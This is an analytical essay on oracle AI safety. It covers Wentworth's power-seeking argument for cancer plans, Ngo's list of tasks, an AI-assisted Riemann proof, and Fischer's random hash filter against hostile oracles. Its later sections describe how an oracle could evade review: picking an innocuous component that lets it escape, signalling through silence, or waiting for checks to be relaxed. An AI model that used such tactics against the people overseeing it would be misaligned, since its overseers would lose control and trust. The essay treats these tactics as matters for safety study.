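A longer hint isn't always better, even for the same reader. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model progressively more steps of a worked solution and recorded when it succeeded. The model solved between 36 and 50 per cent of the problems without a hint. On 68 to 75 per cent of the problems, adding a step sometimes turned a success back into a failure. A few pivotal steps, mostly early ones, mattered much more than the number of steps. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer hints from small models were associated with smaller improvements. Harder problems might get longer hints, so the researchers also compared 100 examples of similar difficulty. In those examples, the short, targeted hints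 led to correct answers, and the long ones were mostly noise.

Two hints of similar length can also differ greatly in how much of the problem they solve. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that states the factors, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). A student could have thought of the first hint unaided and still has to do the algebra, while the second gives them the important step. According to the paper, solutions that rely on the second kind of hint are likely to be less useful for training a model to work without hints.

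*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) has a small model and a stronger teacher write a solution together, with a number H setting how much the teacher influences each word. At H = 0 the small model works alone. As H grows, the teacher takes over, until every small model gets the same score because none of them contributes anything. Getting ten yes-or-no answers about Haiku's own draft is close to H = 0, while reading out a complete design one bit at a time is like a very high H.

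Most of these experiments used problems with a known answer, often a single number. A GPQA answer is one of four letters, so 2 bits would identify the right one and ten answers are more than the reader needs. MBPP came closest to a design question because it asks for a working program, but its exercises are entry-level, and Haiku had solved 60 per cent of the full set without help. Designing an engine or a drug involves many more choices, and a reader with a poor first draft may not know which of them to ask about. Haiku's difficulty with ten questions is therefore weak evidence that a cap would work against a skilled engineer, or against a stronger model that had learned to ask about groups of designs instead of its own mistakes.

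## A plan to cure cancer: does a narrower target mean a more dangerous answer?

Wentworth's fusion generator was one dangerous design that nobody had meant to be dangerous. In a later conversation he argued that people should expect the same trouble from almost any plan for doing something very hard, even if an honest oracle wrote it. Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, published a partly fictional version of the conversation as *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*

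### The argument from the space of plans

Yudkowsky had been arguing to the AI researcher Richard Ngo that consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by working out what they will lead to, appears wherever something optimizes hard. Raemon, who was trying to explain this point, took it as a warning about AI systems that develop agents with their own goals inside them. Wentworth answered with an example that has no such agent. Someone builds an oracle, makes it as honest and easy to inspect as they can, and asks it for a plan to cure cancer.

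Nearly all possible plans for curing cancer would fail. Wentworth expects most of the successful ones to rely on consequentialist planning and to gather resources, because power helps with almost any hard task. He also expects most of these to gather power in ways that are bad for people. A goal-seeking planner takes few bits to specify, but human values are complicated and take many, so plans that respect them are a small minority. If the oracle returns a plan because it works, the plan will probably be harmful. The danger comes from the search for plans, so it remains even if the oracle never acts.

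Raemon gave two reasons to doubt that people can read the plans and throw away the bad ones: they may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and they may have to read a great many before they reach a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding that about half are reasonable. If only one working plan in 2^20 is harmless, 100 working plans would include a harmless one about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding one would take about a million plans, which at an hour each is 120 years of reading day and night. Training the oracle to give only reasonable-looking plans might not help, since the training could also favour harmful plans that look reasonable.

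### What the counting covers

The argument combines five claims:

1. Few of all possible plans cure cancer.
2. Most plans that cure cancer gather power.
3. Most ways of gathering power harm people, because human values take many bits to specify.
4. The oracle's choice resembles a random draw from the plans that work.
5. Readers can't reliably pick out the harmless plans.

The claim that few plans would cure cancer is surely true, and it is the only claim here that rests on counting alone. If one plan in 2^100 cures cancer, a working plan has 100 bits of optimization, even if every working plan is harmless.

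Whether working plans gather power depends on medicine and on how the world works. One reply under the dialogue argued that they probably involve a planner of some kind, because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. If each experiment has four possible results, a plan for 20 experiments in a row would have to cover 4^20, or about a trillion, sequences of results. Writing "run the experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next" is much shorter, but then something has to do the thinking, and people have to trust it. The reply conceded that cancer might be an exception, because a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure it. A plan that needs a thinker could also give that job to a hospital's research staff.

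The claim about human values is partly a counting argument. If making a working plan harmless takes 20 more bits, only one working plan in 2^20 is harmless. But the number of extra bits depends on how much the plan would change the world. A plan to reorganize the world economy around cancer research would have to specify a great deal about what people want to keep. A recipe for a drug can leave out human values because it leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

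The random draw is an assumption about the oracle. An oracle that learned from medical journals would presumably be much more likely to propose clinical trials than seizing a country's laboratories. If its makers then reward it only for the chance of success, its proposals may move away from what doctors would suggest. Wentworth's list has no agreed weights, so "most plans" is as unclear as "most recipes" was for alloys.

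Even on Wentworth's premises, a narrower target doesn't mean a more dangerous answer. If the scorer ranks harmless cures above harmful ones, then with the numbers above, a harmful cure has 100 bits of optimization and a harmless cure has 120. A rule that blocked every answer above 110 bits would let the harmful cures through and stop the harmless ones.

### Ngo's list of tasks

Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks in the same argument. His list was beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem (how to make an AI's goals match what people want) and taking over the galaxy.

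Bits can be counted the same way for every task. Suppose a chess game lasts 40 moves, and only one of about 30 legal moves is good enough each time. Winning then takes 40 × log2(30), or about 196 bits, nearly twice the figure supposed for the cure. Yet chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without gathering any power. Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess, very probably fails for the poem and, at a guess, fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Cancer falls somewhere in between, and the argument gives no reason to group it with the galaxy rather than with chess.

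One possible reason is that people need a lot of initiative and planning to cure a disease. Ngo answered that humans are poorly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess. A system with much less drive to pursue goals in the world might beat them at medical research too.

Another commenter objected that a sufficiently powerful optimizer isn't safe even at chess. If its only goal were to beat the grandmaster, it might collect computers to check its moves, armour its servers against shutdown, and drug its opponent. Ngo accepted that such a system would misbehave at almost any task. He was asking whether the first AI able to do each task would have to be that kind of system.

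Ngo compared this with evolution. Humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped their intelligence more for building civilizations than for mathematics. An AI might instead become much better at science than at seizing power. Ngo expected this difference to stop mattering once systems were capable enough to take over anyway. He reported that Yudkowsky considers intelligence and agency too closely linked for the difference to help even with the first useful systems, but said he himself was less sure.

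Within one kind of task, a narrower target can be more dangerous. A commenter suggested that the easiest way to found a ten-trillion-dollar company is probably to build a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation. Suppose 1,000 plans lead to a billion-dollar company, and 100 of them cause hyperinflation. Only ten plans lead to a ten-trillion-dollar company, and nine of those cause hyperinflation. The target is then 100 times smaller, which adds 6.6 bits, and the harmful share rises from 10 per cent to 90 because almost none of the ordinary plans reach the higher valuation. A stronger opponent in chess also narrows the target, by leaving fewer good moves, but this adds no danger because every option is still a chess move.

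### The Riemann hypothesis

One task on Ngo's list, proving the Riemann hypothesis, has since been done. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had also announced the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof he had found with Claude.

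Levent Alpöge's own statement is the main account of how they did it, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had them combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he found the right place to apply them to the full problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it suggested how many times to repeat a central step, which he considered enough to astonish other mathematicians.

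The proof was a 17-million-line file for Lean, the proof assistant that had checked the Jacobian result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after running it through several independent checkers.

According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), within a week Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions of the proof, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines, which prove the same results. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, the answer length fell from 5.4 billion bits to 24 million (own arithmetic). The long version has about 200 times as many bits as the shortest, but that doesn't make it 200 times as dangerous.

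Mathematicians would have learned very little from the verdict alone, because they had long assumed that the hypothesis was true. Almost everything new was in the argument. Someone already 99 per cent sure would have gained about 0.01 bits from a trusted oracle's "true", far less than "false" could give about the Jacobian conjecture.

The proof supports Ngo's guess. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude and Alpöge proved it without doing anything like that, so an extremely narrow target in mathematics evidently doesn't require a plan that takes power from people.

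Ngo's other hope, that the first AI able to do a very hard task might not be very agentic, got less support. Claude worked with a mathematician who steered it, rather than as a passive oracle. In an earlier attempt at the problem, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens (fragments of text). It improved a related bound but left the hypothesis open, and Anthropic described the improvement as an unintended by-product of the original request. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always work. The agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations sometimes break down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

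A harmless answer can also come from a system with worrying abilities. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind its proof to work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. Understanding AI allows that he may be right, but suggests that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

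Forecasts made shortly before the proof give us reason to distrust anyone's sense of where the dangerous tasks begin. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date only 35 days earlier. People who were wrong by decades about when AI could do one task on Ngo's list probably can't say with much confidence what kind of AI the other tasks will require.

### Contact with the physical world

A commenter on Ngo's reply offered a better dividing line than difficulty alone, arguing that whether an AI can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is very hard but just as isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Building a billion-dollar company is hard and involves customers, rivals and governments. The poem is harder to classify because it has to impress people, and an AI might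 find it easier to manipulate the judges than to write well.

Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and entanglement rather than at half or ten times that level. The commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold. But a company that has to sell a real product against strong competition needs an AI that can outwit people, and an AI that can outwit competitors isn't far from being able to outwit its owners.

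Curing cancer would involve patients, laboratories, regulators and a lot of money. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that AI will overturn purely deductive subjects first, because sciences such as physics need experiments to decide between theories. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, concludes from the Riemann proof that intelligence no longer holds AI back from beating the best humans at everything, and that only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" remain, according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*. They disagree about how large an obstacle experiments are. If either is right, though, a cancer plan would need other people and their equipment in a way that mathematics doesn't.

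How isolated a task is also depends on the wording of the question. One commenter imagined a player asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster at chess. The oracle tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about his affair, and loses on purpose. If the player had asked for the strongest move in a given position, the answer would have been a chess move. For cancer, someone could ask which of 1,000 molecules binds best to a certain protein, instead of asking for the plan most likely to rid the world of the disease.

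Even the Riemann proof had some contact with the outside world, because people had to open it as a computer file. The checkers worked from an inert export, in case the original files contained malicious code.

Isolation is a better guide than the number of bits to whether an AI has any reason to interfere with people during its search. But it is a poor guide to how readers will use the result, since an oracle could design Wentworth's generator by calculation alone.

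### Fischer's random filter

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer (2024) proposed a method for getting a useful plan from a hostile oracle. The method assumes that only a tiny share of satisfactory answers are dangerous, which is almost the opposite of Wentworth's assumption.

Fischer reasons from Yudkowsky's measure. An answer that secretly serves the oracle's own purposes, such as a cancer plan that also sets the oracle free, has to hit a second target besides the one people asked for. Taking over the world is very difficult, so plans that do it must be rare, and they should also be a tiny minority of the plans that would satisfy the person who asked. A hostile oracle is dangerous because it can find and choose one of these plans.

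The method takes away most of that choice:

1. Define a test for satisfactory answers. The answer only has to be good enough, since a demand for the very best one would leave few harmless options.
2. Pick a random rule that accepts one possible answer in m, whatever its content. Fischer uses a hash function, like the ones that scrambled the curve seeds, and accepts an answer only if its scrambled value is a particular number.
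3. Ask the oracle for an answer that is satisfactory and that the rule accepts, and check both.

Suppose there are 2^100 satisfactory plans and 2^60 of them are dangerous, or about one in a trillion. With m set to 2^90, about 2^10, or 1,024, satisfactory plans remain. The chance that they include a dangerous plan is at most 2^60 ÷ 2^90, or about one in a billion. The oracle can choose freely among the 1,024, which gives it 10 bits of choice, but almost certainly none of them is dangerous. The 2^k bound gives the same result, since 10 bits can raise a risk of 2^−40 to at most 2^−30.

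If m were 2^100, about one satisfactory plan would remain on average, so the oracle would have almost no choice. Its answer would be close to a random draw from the satisfactory plans.

Choosing m is hard because nobody can count the satisfactory or dangerous plans, though Fischer suggests estimating the number of satisfactory ones from similar problems with known solutions. If m is too large, there may be no acceptable plan, and the oracle will truthfully report that it found nothing. But a hostile oracle could give the same report while waiting for people to relax the rule. If they lowered m to 2^60, one dangerous plan would get through on average. Fischer would guard against this by comparing several different oracles, but concedes that they might all follow the same deceptive strategy. The oracle can also send a signal by choosing when to stay silent.

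The rule also makes the oracle's work much harder. An oracle that could only try satisfactory plans one at a time would need about 2^90 attempts, which would take 39 billion years at a billion attempts a second (own arithmetic). Fischer designed the extreme version of the rule for an oracle of unlimited power. For a weaker one, he suggests a milder rule that leaves a few dangerous plans but makes them too hard to find.

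### One choice between ordinary components

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that Fischer was guarding against the wrong danger, because a plan can end in disaster through something it leaves out. Most computer systems are insecure because security takes skill and constant effort. In Gwern's scenario, an oracle's plan to cure cancer does what people asked and contains nothing hostile. People inspect it repeatedly and find nothing wrong. But the plan lacks a routine precaution, so outsiders copy the oracle, and soon thousands of people are using it without safeguards.

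Failures like this could be common among workable plans even if every component is fairly reliable. If a plan has 20 components and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of letting outsiders in, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent.

A high starting risk makes a small amount of hostile choice much more serious. Suppose a plan needs one of two ordinary components, A or B, which work equally well and are equally common in workable plans. The oracle has an 80 per cent chance of getting out if the plan uses A, and no chance if it uses B. A random workable plan has a 40 per cent risk, but a hostile oracle that controls only this choice would pick A and raise the risk to 80 per cent. Reviewers would see only a sensible component with honest arguments in its favour, and they would get A every time even if they asked for the plan dozens of times.

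One bit can at most double a risk. If a random workable plan is dangerous one time in a billion, the oracle's bit can raise the risk to two in a billion, an unnoticeable increase. If the starting risk is 40 per cent, the same bit can raise it to 80 per cent, an increase 400 million times as large. A well-meaning person who controlled that bit could instead choose B and remove the whole 40 per cent.

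Another commenter defended Fischer, arguing that his filter might leave the oracle with two complete plans but doesn't let it choose the one component that matters, since both plans might use B. The commenter thought Gwern's example would take far more than one bit of the kind of choice Fischer allows. Fischer agreed and added that measuring optimization in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

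The objection is correct, but it helps less than they suggest. If the oracle chooses between two random plans, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one uses A, so the risk is 60 per cent instead of 80. The table extends this to more plans (own arithmetic).

| Plans left after the filter | Free choice in bits | Risk if half of workable plans use A | Risk if one plan in a billion is dangerous |
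|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 2 in a billion |
| 4 | 2 | 75% | 4 in a billion |
| 10 | 3.3 | 79.9% | 10 in a billion |
| 1,024 | 10 | 80% | about 1 in a million |

When half of all workable plans contain the harmful component, two bits of optimization are enough to give the oracle most of what it is optimizing for. It would need about 10 bits to find a component that appears in only one plan in 1,000.

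Fischer mostly accepted Gwern's distinction between harm that somebody selects and harm that comes from neglect. He still thought removing the selected kind would be extremely useful, because people would then face only ordinary accidents and human attackers instead of a superintelligent opponent. They could prevent the leak in Gwern's story by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different one. Gwern answered that people probably wouldn't have planned to connect language models to the internet either, but they did. Fischer conceded that his method can't make everyone careful.

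Fischer also limited the filter's use to goals that most satisfactory plans achieve without setting the oracle free. This is a serious restriction, because the filter can't reduce the risk below the share of satisfactory plans that are dangerous. If Wentworth is right about cancer, a random working plan is probably harmful, so the filter would probably let a harmful one through. Another commenter doubted that Fischer's assumption holds for any plan ambitious enough to change the world's future, since such plans tend to involve technology that could also take over the world.

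Formal proofs are a more promising use, and Fischer thought his method could handle them. A program can test whether a proof is correct, and an inert proof file has few components that could give anyone unauthorized access. People reading a plan to cure cancer would have to examine many such components and notice what was missing from each.
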